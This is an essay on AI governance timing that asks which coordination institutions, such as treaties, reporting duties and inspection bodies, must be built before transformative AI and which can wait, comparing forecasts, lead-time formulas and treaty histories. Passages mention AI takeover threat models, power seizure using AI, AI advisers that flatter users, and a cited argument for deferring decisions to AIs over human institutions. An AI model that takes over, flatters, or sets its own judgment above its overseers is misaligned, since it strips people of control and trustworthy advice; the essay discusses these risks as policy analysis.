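# Which coordination institutions must exist before transformative AI, and which can wait

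## The question and its background

A coordination institution is a lasting rule, body or procedure that lets parties with different interests act together. Examples include treaties, standards bodies, tribunals and hotlines between governments. People who work on AI governance disagree about which of these institutions must be working before AI transforms the economy and scientific research, and which can wait until AI can help design them.

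Suppose a government learns that the models at an AI lab on its territory now do most of the lab's research, so that each model largely builds the next. Officials think they have weeks to respond. They have to decide whether to call the lab's chief executive, competing labs, allied governments or perhaps a rival government whose own labs are close behind, and what to ask for, from a few figures to a halt. Somebody also has to check the answer, because the lab knows far more about its models than any ministry does and has commercial reasons to keep most of what it knows private. Much of this is routine if a list of questions, a legal duty to answer them and a team of inspectors already exist, but otherwise the officials must create them in the same few weeks.

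Something close to this happened in Britain at the end of November 2026. The AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced AI systems, briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks. Its directors put the warning in writing on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham had spoken that Saturday to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace, and what governments should do. On the Monday he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, and he proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's 2027 presidency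 of the G20.

Burnham knew whom to call, and the institute could check the answers. Rishi Sunak had announced it at a summit three years earlier, when he was prime minister, as The Star recounted in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It was less clear what Burnham could ask for. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they could decline.

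### What the terms mean

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition is based on effects, so a model that outperformed every mathematician but left work, war and politics roughly as they were would not qualify.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of technical progress may happen in a few years or less. Writers measure this progress differently. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) measures progress in AI itself, with years of advances made in months or less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) focuses mostly on the resulting technology of every kind, from weapons to medicine, with a century's worth developed in about a decade.

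The mechanism is a loop in which better AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI systems. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* uses "AI R&D automation" for handing research work to AI, as labs do today, and "recursive self-improvement" for a loop that needs no humans.

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on whether the automated workforce grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as academics, express this as one number, *r*, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, holds steady if it is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as it stays above 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If those values held and nothing else got in the way, the pace would rise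 tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks.

That condition is also far from certain. The data behind *r* are thin, and Chan and colleagues list several other things that could slow the loop: shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can take three months or more no matter who runs them. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, and they found no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs.

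Lead time is the time from the decision to build an institution until it works. Warning time is the time from when people recognise they need an institution until it must work. In the opening case, the warning time is a few weeks.

### Four stages of readiness

"This institution must exist before transformative AI" is an ambiguous sentence, because an institution can exist to four different degrees.

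| Stage | What exists | What officials in the opening case could do |
|---|---|---|
| Worked-out design | A plan detailed enough to adopt, which nobody has yet accepted | Send the lab a ready-made list of questions and hope for answers |
| Agreed text | Wording that the parties have accepted but that does not yet bind them | Remind the lab, or another government, of what it signed |
| Legal force | Binding duties; for a treaty, this begins at entry into force, the date on which it binds the states that have ratified it | Demand an answer and penalise a refusal |
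| Working body | Staff, money, equipment and powers | Send in people who know where to look |

Some stages of building an institution take much more time and effort than others. A few specialists can write a design in months and discard it if it turns out badly. Agreeing on a text requires concessions from parties who may dislike each other. Giving that text legal force involves legislatures, which have their own calendars, and a working body has to hire people the labs also want.

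The stages also do not always arrive in order. The AI Security Institute has staff and expertise, which puts it near the last stage, yet Burnham was asking the companies for openness. The reverse also happens. Mandatory reporting rules for AI companies already exist, but Chan and colleagues find that these rules either do not adequately cover the labs' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which figures the labs must report. They propose reporting the share of research contributions that AI produces, gains in algorithmic efficiency, and the split of spending between people and computing, but this proposal is so far only a design.

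Much of the disagreement is only apparent. Someone who wants a treaty "in place" before transformative AI and someone who thinks it "can wait" may both accept that a draft should be ready by next year. They still disagree about the later, more expensive stages.

### Build now, or wait

People who want to build coordination institutions now argue that AI is advancing faster than institutions can respond. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and an adviser to the previous prime minister, told The Star that she is kept up at night by the speed of the technology relative to the institutions that must respond to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the worry with a thought experiment that compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's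 ultimatum. The United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all have to form in less than eight months.

They think even this scenario is too optimistic, because it speeds up diplomacy as much as weapons development. AI would accelerate research far more than it would accelerate people, elections or legislative sessions. In their more realistic version, the century of technology unfolds at its normal pace, but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

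They conclude from this that some solutions, mainly agreements to share power, are feasible only if work on them starts before the explosion. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that governments should prepare legal, institutional and physical safeguards in advance, because these can take years to set up, and activate them as evidence comes in. Some politicians go further. Darren Jones, a former British minister, called in September for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, in a letter quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

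The case for waiting is that AI may soon help people design better institutions. If AI systems are about to become better than people at law, economics and the analysis of incentives, a team that starts in two years with their help may overtake a team that starts today without it. This approach, delegation to AI, means leaving the design of an institution to later, more capable AI systems, while people still decide whether to adopt the result. A strong form of it is common among those who expect superintelligence. As MacAskill and Moorhouse describe that view, everything depends on alignment, meaning whether AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. On this view, no treaty will help if alignment fails, and aligned AI can solve the remaining problems if it succeeds. People can also favour waiting simply because they expect a later start to produce better designs in time.

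The other half of the case is that early institutions may be wrong, and wrong institutions are hard to remove. This is an example of lock-in, where a choice becomes very hard to reverse. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare urgently, concede that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

Ignorance is a more ordinary danger than abuse. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a research group, still treated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete as the best single piece of evidence for predicting automated coding. By August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in that method and preferred one based on how much AI speeds up programmers. A treaty drafted in the spring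 around the first measure would have looked dated by the end of summer.

This is a good argument against writing technical thresholds into law too early, but a much weaker one against hiring inspectors, who can learn a new measure. Delegation helps most with the first stage of readiness, since even an excellent draft does little to speed up ratification. The time left therefore matters a great deal to both sides.

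### The pace of AI research in late 2026

Until recently, outsiders had to guess how much AI research AI systems were doing. In September 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

"Led" here means level 4 on a scale that runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person supervises, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). None of the work that Anthropic measured reached level 5, though the AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude investigate how staff carried them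 out. A separate Claude evaluator then assigned the levels. Because Anthropic used its own model to grade that model's involvement, the exact percentage is less trustworthy than the direction.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November with the subtitle "The jagged frontier", reported that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, noted that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. In an earlier report of 6 September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

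Neither set of numbers measures the overall speed of progress, because a lab can automate a quarter of its work and still be waiting for the same training run. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the overall effect in an eleven-week study of Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other labs.

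The study is also the closest thing so far to a trial of the opening case, with an outside body checking what a lab reports about itself. It was only a partial success. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could speed up other developers, is fair, but the redactions leave everyone else taking METR's word.

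A company and a well-informed reviewer can also disagree, months later, about whether a model crossed a warning threshold, and time spent on that dispute is no longer available for acting on the warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

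The AI Security Institute's letter of 29 November drew on the same company figures. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes its main passages. In the letter, De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. They also reported that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity. But the institute's *Technical primer*, published the next day, describes the extent and pace of further automation as uncertain and gives reasons why progress could slow down or speed up.

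### How far forecasts differ

The detailed forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term refers roughly to AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team in the world if it could not have both. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

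These forecasts have changed a lot. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found measurable progress running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*; they later revised this to about 75%. In August the most bullish of the group put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The METR study followed, and Lifland and colleagues name it as the biggest single reason they changed their minds. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they inferred from the study. A surprise of that size could mean that the model was badly wrong, or that the acceleration is smaller than it looks. If METR's lower readings are more accurate, a fair part of November's shift should reverse.

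Others disagree in both directions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz adds that there are many sceptics. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. These forecasts concern different events, and none is quite a forecast of transformative AI, which also depends on how quickly the rest of society adopts the technology.

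The spread in these forecasts matters for planning mainly when an institution would take between one and three years to build. In those cases, whether to start now can depend on whether planners use Lifland's dates or Patel's. An institution that takes five years to build would come too late for any of these dates, even if work on it began tomorrow, and one that takes three months could probably wait under most of them.

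## How to tell whether an institution can wait

Some people see no need to compare building times with forecasts, because they expect AI to build the institutions. Their strongest argument is the all-or-nothing view of alignment, which holds that misaligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would make every institution irrelevant, while aligned superintelligence could design better ones than any committee can today.

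A more modest version of the argument is that work done now may be wasted. *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on priorities for AI strategy researchers, predicts that AI will add so much research capacity that today's work could be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it is useful before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for drug discovery. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, a chemist who searches by hand today makes a difference only for the short time until it does.

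A 2026 essay from Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, goes further and argues for handing decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments. It predicts that such AIs will be more virtuous than people, much smarter, and quicker to make the hard decisions that an intelligence explosion would force. If that is right, the slowness of human institutions is a reason to rely on them less.

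### Two weak points in the dilemma

The first half of the dilemma does not really support waiting. When MacAskill and Moorhouse posted their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greg Colbourn replied that the risk of AI takeover overrides every other concern in it. He put the chance of takeover at about 90% if anyone builds superintelligence, and he wanted a well-enforced global moratorium as soon as possible. A moratorium is a demanding coordination institution, because states would have to negotiate it, join it and check each other's data centres. Someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence would be misaligned should therefore want at least this institution sooner than anyone else does.

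Moorhouse answered by comparing a person who puts takeover risk at 60% with one who puts it at 1%. If work against takeover and other preparation are equally tractable and neglected, the first person should value work against takeover 60 times as highly as the second does, but should still value other preparation about 0.4 times as highly, because there is a 40% chance that it will matter. For Colbourn, who puts the risk at 90%, the second figure is about 0.1. Colbourn thought even this was too high, because most other preparation is redundant if the only way to avoid takeover is not to build superintelligence. That follows from his premises. People who are less sure that alignment is hopeless should discount the other institutions somewhat, but they have no reason to drop them.

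The second half depends heavily on what "aligned" means. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that AIs that people defer to must be corrigible, or roughly, willing to accept correction, and also wise and competent enough to avoid catastrophic choices. Each generation must also pass on more of these qualities to the next.

An AI can also be perfectly aligned with the wrong person. If a small group uses intermediate-level AI to seize a country or an AI company, the superintelligence that arrives later will belong to that group, and nobody else will be able to use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger would come earlier than an AI takeover, because an AI could take over more easily with help from people who already hold power.

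### What AI help would come too late for

Some problems may arrive before AI can help with them. One is a seizure of power. Another is AI that interferes with public reasoning, for instance through mass persuasion, before anyone can use AI to govern the disruption competently. In such cases, it does not matter how good later AI systems are.

Sometimes a fairly simple early institution, such as an agreement that postpones the problem, makes it safe to wait for a more complicated one. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that states could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for a time, or to send them only with wide approval. That would leave time to work out, with AI's help, how to govern settlement.

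The chance to deal with a problem can also come before the problem does. The norms countries are now setting on autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged. Some agreements to share power may be possible only before anyone knows who will gain from them.

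Early norms do not always hold, however. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that many governments feared the spread of lethal autonomous weapons, yet quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them because they sympathised with its cause. If parties will drop a norm as soon as it becomes inconvenient, the chance to set it early is a poor reason to rush an institution into place.

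Time lags are a more dependable reason not to wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that new institutions and treaties could take years to negotiate, even with superintelligence. They add that officials need time to learn the background to decisions they will have to make quickly. Political terms and chief executives' tenures usually last years, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may well be those chosen before it.

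The last reason is that AI help does not automatically reach the people who need it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Procurement rules, data privacy concerns and distrust can all cause such delays. Governments can change the rules and train their staff in advance. Researchers can gather data and define questions so that AI becomes useful for a particular problem a few months sooner, which might matter during an intelligence explosion.

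Early work can also affect who gets AI advice and what the advice is like. For example, an AI adviser might help a politician pursue narrow self-interest or refuse to, and it might flatter its users or challenge them. People who plan to delegate the design of institutions to AI have more reason than most to care about these choices now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do accept waiting in some cases. They expect nanotechnology, and technology that shapes human preferences, to come late in an intelligence explosion, and see limited value in preparing for them now. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in these fields, because events there could affect other problems. Waiting is reasonable in these cases because AI help would arrive well before the problem does.

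### How much AI can shorten the wait

Whether AI help arrives in time also depends on how much of the work AI can do. A simple formula shows why. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let H be the months that need human consent, such as negotiation, votes and ratification. Let M be the months of work that AI can do, such as drafting and legal analysis. If AI speeds up that work by a factor of s, the lead time T is:

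T = H + M/s

Suppose an institution needs 18 months of each.

| Speed-up, s | Lead time, T | Ready with 24 months' warning? | Ready with 12 months' warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI help) | 36 months | No | No |
| 2 | 27 months | No | No |
| 10 | 19.8 months | Yes | No |
| 100 | 18.2 months | Yes | No |

A tenfold speed-up saves more than 16 months, but going from tenfold to a hundredfold saves less than two more. No speed-up can bring the lead time below 18 months. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it is sped up.

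If the warning time, W, is shorter than H, the institution cannot wait, however good AI becomes. If W is longer than H, waiting works if s is at least M/(W − H). The work has to go three times as fast with 24 months' warning and nine times as fast with 20 months' warning. A planner who overestimates the warning time by four months could need three times the speed-up they expected.

The split between H and M matters as much as the total. Suppose two projects would each take 18 months today. The first is a worked-out design that needs one month of human consent and 17 months of work that AI can do. If AI makes that work ten times faster, the project takes 2.7 months. The second is the ratification of a finished text, which needs 17 months of consent and one month of work, so the same speed-up only shortens it to 17.1 months. The same institution can therefore be safe to postpone at one stage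 of readiness but not at another.

By the same formula, a team that starts in two years with AI's help would not overtake one that starts today if the project takes 18 months of each kind of work. The team that starts today finishes in month 36 even if it never uses AI. The team that waits finishes in month 43.8, even if AI makes one kind of work ten times as fast. It could finish first only if AI help arrived within about 16 months and the other team didn't use it. But the other team could adopt the same tools on the same day, so on this model a later start never leads to an earlier finish. Any benefit of waiting has to come from something else, such as a better design or less wasted effort.

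The weakest assumption is that H stays fixed. AI might find compromises that negotiators had missed, or brief legislators faster. A crisis can also shorten H, and Chesterman holds that major change in global institutions requires one. But some of that time improves decisions. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban Missile Crisis, believed that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and far riskier course. H could also grow if AI produces more proposals than officials can get through.

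Warning time is at least as hard to estimate, because it starts only when people recognise the need. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing in advance on a trigger point for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Officials could then act without first arguing about whether the explosion had started. Colbourn objects to plans of this kind because it could be too late to respond by the time anyone has verified that the trigger point has been reached. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold also suggest that people would still argue about whether a written trigger had been met.

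In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord thinks we are very unlikely to know when transformative AI will arrive until it is upon us. By then, he argues, only knee-jerk responses will be possible. If he is right, planners should expect very little warning, and few institutions that require lengthy human work to set up can wait.

### The cost of acting too early

The formula counts only time, so it always favours starting today. The main argument against starting today is that people may build the wrong thing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic statement of this problem in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) recounts his argument that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent,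 control has become costly and slow.

Chesterman gives examples of regulating too early and too late. Under a literal reading of a 1984 American computer fraud law, people could be jailed for sharing a password with a spouse. Governments left social media alone for two decades and are now struggling with the harms. Regulation can come too early even when the process is slow. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on the future of European AI policy, one expert remarked that many people saw the European Union's AI Act as rushed and too early, even though it took several years to draft.

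*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how industrial democracies have managed such risks since the 1970s, suggests that the dilemma is real but not hopeless. Regulators did best when they already understood how a harm came about, even if the technology was new. For example, a new factory process usually emits familiar pollutants. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where accidents are hard to predict but a limited number of competent organisations run the systems and can build in several layers of protection.

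They did worse when people's reactions to a technology determined most of the risk, or when one name covered many different activities. The article lists AI among these loosely defined technologies. Rules for such a broad category easily restrict the wrong activities, and researchers readily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. AI therefore looks like a hard case for knowledge, but control may be easier for now because, as Chesterman notes, a few private companies make many of the important decisions about the most advanced systems.

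Collingridge advised keeping several options open and preferring decisions with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of correcting a mistake. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling report that he wanted people to avoid decisions they could not take in small steps. This advice is awkward for institution builders, because a long lead time is also the main reason to start early. If a treaty takes years to ratify, amending it may well take years too.

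Economists can calculate the value of waiting. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a policy that would end emissions of a pollutant. The policy would cost an unrecoverable $2 billion and prevent damage with an expected value of $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour adopting it immediately. But in ten years, society will learn whether each ton does half the expected damage or one and a half times as much, with equal odds, and if it does half, the policy is not worth its cost.

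Waiting ten years saves an expected $1.33 billion, partly because society may never have to pay for the policy. It also adds an expected $1.24 billion in damage, so waiting is better by about $90 million. This result is sensitive to how quickly the pollutant disperses. At half the assumed rate, waiting adds $1.49 billion in damage, and society should act now. The case for starting early is stronger when the harm is more permanent.

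Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting, contrary to what many people expect. When Pindyck widens the range of possible damage but keeps the average the same, the advantage of waiting grows to about $500 million. The severe outcome does not affect the comparison, because society would adopt the policy in that case anyway. Waiting is valuable because it lets society avoid a policy it would regret if the problem turned out to be mild. Uncertainty about what AI will do is therefore not enough of a reason to build an institution now.

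Being able to reverse a policy strengthens the case for adopting it now. On Pindyck's numbers, waiting would lose its advantage if society could recover about three-quarters of the $2 billion by cancelling the policy after ten years. For an institution, recovery might mean moving inspectors to other work or letting a law expire on a set date.

Pindyck's example assumes that society can still adopt the policy in ten years and that better information will arrive in time to use. Either assumption can fail for AI. If a bargain is available only today, waiting for better information means giving it up, and Ord doubts that the information will arrive in time. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies should adopt AI, similarly cautions that waiting counts as an option only if there is a credible right to act later and a meaningful decision left to make.

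The same study recommends pilot projects as a middle course between committing and waiting. A company that waits stays flexible but gains no experience of using AI, whereas a company that runs a pilot gains some and can still make the larger decision later. Governments can do much the same with institutions. A trial inspection at one lab would show which questions are worth asking and which records the lab can produce, before any legislature writes the questions into law.

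The worst mistakes are those that become locked in. An early space agreement is worth having because it would last, but its errors would also last for decades. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes that if governments must adopt controls under deep uncertainty, they should be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them later. It proposes giving technically competent bodies more authority to make these changes, and acknowledges that this would shift power away from democratic decision-making. An institution that is easy to correct may also be easy to weaken, so some agreements are worth making hard to change, especially those meant to restrain the powerful.

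### Direction and capacity first

Planners who must start early can do useful work even without knowing exactly what to build. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) asks which work on threats to humanity's survival or long-term future should come first. The main reason to delay is what Ord calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Early work may therefore address the wrong danger or duplicate what others would have done anyway.

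Other kinds of work, such as changing course, are worth more when done early. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career, and so are improvements to how an organisation runs if they are made early. Recruiting people or raising money can multiply the labour available later, and Ord thought an early hour of building a movement could well produce a hundred later hours. His rough guess was that specific research in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on direction or growth might be worth ten times as much. He allowed that some specific research is necessary early on, to find out whether a risk is credible at all.

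This is a reason to work out which coordination institutions are needed and to train people, such as negotiators and inspectors, who could staff several of them.

When Ord was writing, the median date surveyed experts gave for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. That left decades for early recruits to recruit others. Much less time remains now, which weakens the case for slow growth and makes another of his considerations, serial depth, more important. Some projects have stages that must follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding workers at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this factor, and noted that business examples suggested such projects need a couple of years at most. Several forecasts for automated AI research now leave little more time than that.

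In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that needs five years keeps about 80% of its expected value. If the chance were one in two, it would keep half. Ord also warns against fitting long projects too closely to today's world, since different governments and companies may be in charge by 2035. A five-year treaty effort can therefore still be worthwhile if it does not depend on the present leaders and nobody relies on it alone.

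The tests below apply these considerations to a particular institution. A yes to any of the first four is a reason to start now. The answer to the fifth affects how firmly to commit, and the answer to the sixth affects how much to build at first.

1. Could the problem arrive before AI that is able to help with it?
2. Is the human part of the lead time longer than the warning time?
3. Would the parties accept a bargain now that they are likely to refuse later?
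4. Does the institution affect when AI help arrives, who gets it or whether decision-makers can use it?
5. How much would it cost to correct a bad design, and would waiting teach its builders anything in time?
6. Which stage of readiness does the institution need to reach early, and could a trial or a trained staff keep the later stages within reach?

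## How long treaties take

Treaties are probably the slowest coordination institutions to build, because nearly every stage needs somebody's consent. The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in international waters, took about 21 years to enter into force. The UN General Assembly set up a working group in 2004 and called a conference to negotiate a text in December 2017. Governments adopted the text in June 2023 and began signing it that September. The sixtieth state ratified two years later, and after a fixed wait of 120 days the treaty entered into force in January 2026. Its members must hold their first conference within a year of that date and choose a seat for the secretariat there.

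### Who has to agree at each stage

| Stage | Who must consent | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Enough governments to get the subject onto a forum's agenda | Gathering evidence and writing reports |
| Mandate to negotiate | The forum's members, by vote or by consensus | Very little |
| Negotiation | Delegations, and the capitals that instruct them | Drafting, translation, legal analysis, the search for compromises |
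| Signature | Each government | Nothing, since signing takes minutes |
| Ratification | Usually each country's legislature | Briefings, and drafts of the national laws that the treaty requires |
| Entry into force | As many states as the treaty specifies, sometimes including named ones | Nothing, since the treaty fixes the wait |
| Working secretariat | The member states, which set its budget, seat and leadership | Training, software and routine administration |

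AI can help most during negotiation, but talks seldom drag on because negotiators lack a draft. The World Health Organization says it adopted its Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left an annex for later. The annex will govern how countries share both data on new pathogens and the vaccines that result. NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes the dispute, but its headline is premature because states cannot sign the agreement until they finish the annex.

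Rich countries want scientists to have fast, open access to the data. Poorer countries, which waited for vaccines during COVID-19, want a guaranteed share of the products before they share the data. One proposed compromise would leave the data open and require a contract only from companies that want to sell a product. Sangeeta Shashikant, a legal adviser to the nonprofit Third World Network, objects that a company asked to sign five years later can refuse. An AI system could quickly draft many more compromises, but the poorer countries would still worry about giving up their leverage.

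Delegates can also have good reasons to go slowly. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates were still discussing the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" in September 2026, and that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

Ratification depends on legislatures, and one failed vote can block a treaty for decades. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in 1996. The Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and the United States has still not ratified it. Countries with left-wing leaders tend to ratify faster than those with right-wing leaders, so an election can change the timetable.

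Governments can save a lot of time by letting the stages of a treaty overlap. While states were ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, a preparatory commission hired and trained inspectors, who could then start work within weeks of its entry into force. A similar commission has built most of the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban treaty, which is not yet in force. States can also apply a treaty provisionally, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main set of rules for world trade, from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

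### From text to legal force

The best data cover the later stages. *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, from the nonprofit Knowledge Ecology International, gives the time between agreement and entry into force for 50 treaties. The median was 3.56 years for the 29 treaties on intellectual property and 1.86 years for the other 21. The means were higher, at 4.13 and 3.42 years, because a few treaties took a very long time.

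The slower treaties needed ratification by a median of 5 countries, compared with 20 for the faster ones, so a low threshold does not guarantee speed. Drafters may choose a low threshold because they expect little enthusiasm for the treaty. A treaty can also take much longer to enter into force than to negotiate. For two 1996 copyright treaties, KEI records less than two years of negotiations on the text, followed by more than five years before either entered into force.

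Among 255 treaties that opened for ratification between 1950 and 2000, a country that had not yet ratified had roughly a 2% chance of doing so in each of the first few years, and the chance then gradually fell. With 190 eligible countries, a 2% chance would mean about four ratifications a year. The High Seas Treaty was slow, but its ratification was unusually quick, with 60 ratifications in two years.

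Data on the earlier stages are much scarcer. IEADB, a University of Oregon database of environmental agreements, gives the dates of signature and entry into force but not the start of talks. Research on how states ratify arms control agreements is also recent. Onderco and Vignoli (2025) describe *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* as the first comprehensive study of the subject.

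### Seven treaties compared

The table compares seven well-known treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits the spread of nuclear weapons, the Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel landmines. "Talks begin" means when a forum or host government formally started or authorised work on a treaty.

| Treaty | Talks begin | Text adopted | In force | Start to text | Text to force |
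|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nov 1965 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 2 years 7 months | 1 year 9 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | Sept 1992 | April 1997 | About 12 years | 4 years 8 months |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Jan 1994 | Sept 1996 | No | 2 years 8 months | Over 30 years so far |
| Montreal Protocol | Dec 1986 | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | 9 months | 1 year 4 months |
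| Ottawa landmine treaty | Oct 1996 | Sept 1997 | March 1999 | 11 months | 1 year 5 months |
| High Seas Treaty | Dec 2017 | June 2023 | Jan 2026 | 5 years 6 months | 2 years 7 months |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Dec 2021 | May 2025 | No | 3 years 6 months | Over 18 months so far |

These start dates understate how long the treaties took, because people had already done a lot of work before each one. Ireland first proposed limits on the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy ozone. Campaigners against landmines formed an international coalition in 1992.

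The Montreal Protocol had the shortest negotiation, but governments had already agreed on the Vienna Convention of 1985, a general treaty that committed them to cooperate on ozone and gave them a way to add protocols. Only a few companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals. DuPont, the largest, publicly backed international limits shortly before the talks opened, when it could hope to sell substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

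Canada sped up the landmine talks by bypassing states that opposed a ban. In October 1996, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a ban by the end of 1997. Negotiators met outside the UN forum on conventional weapons, where any state could block a decision, and could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

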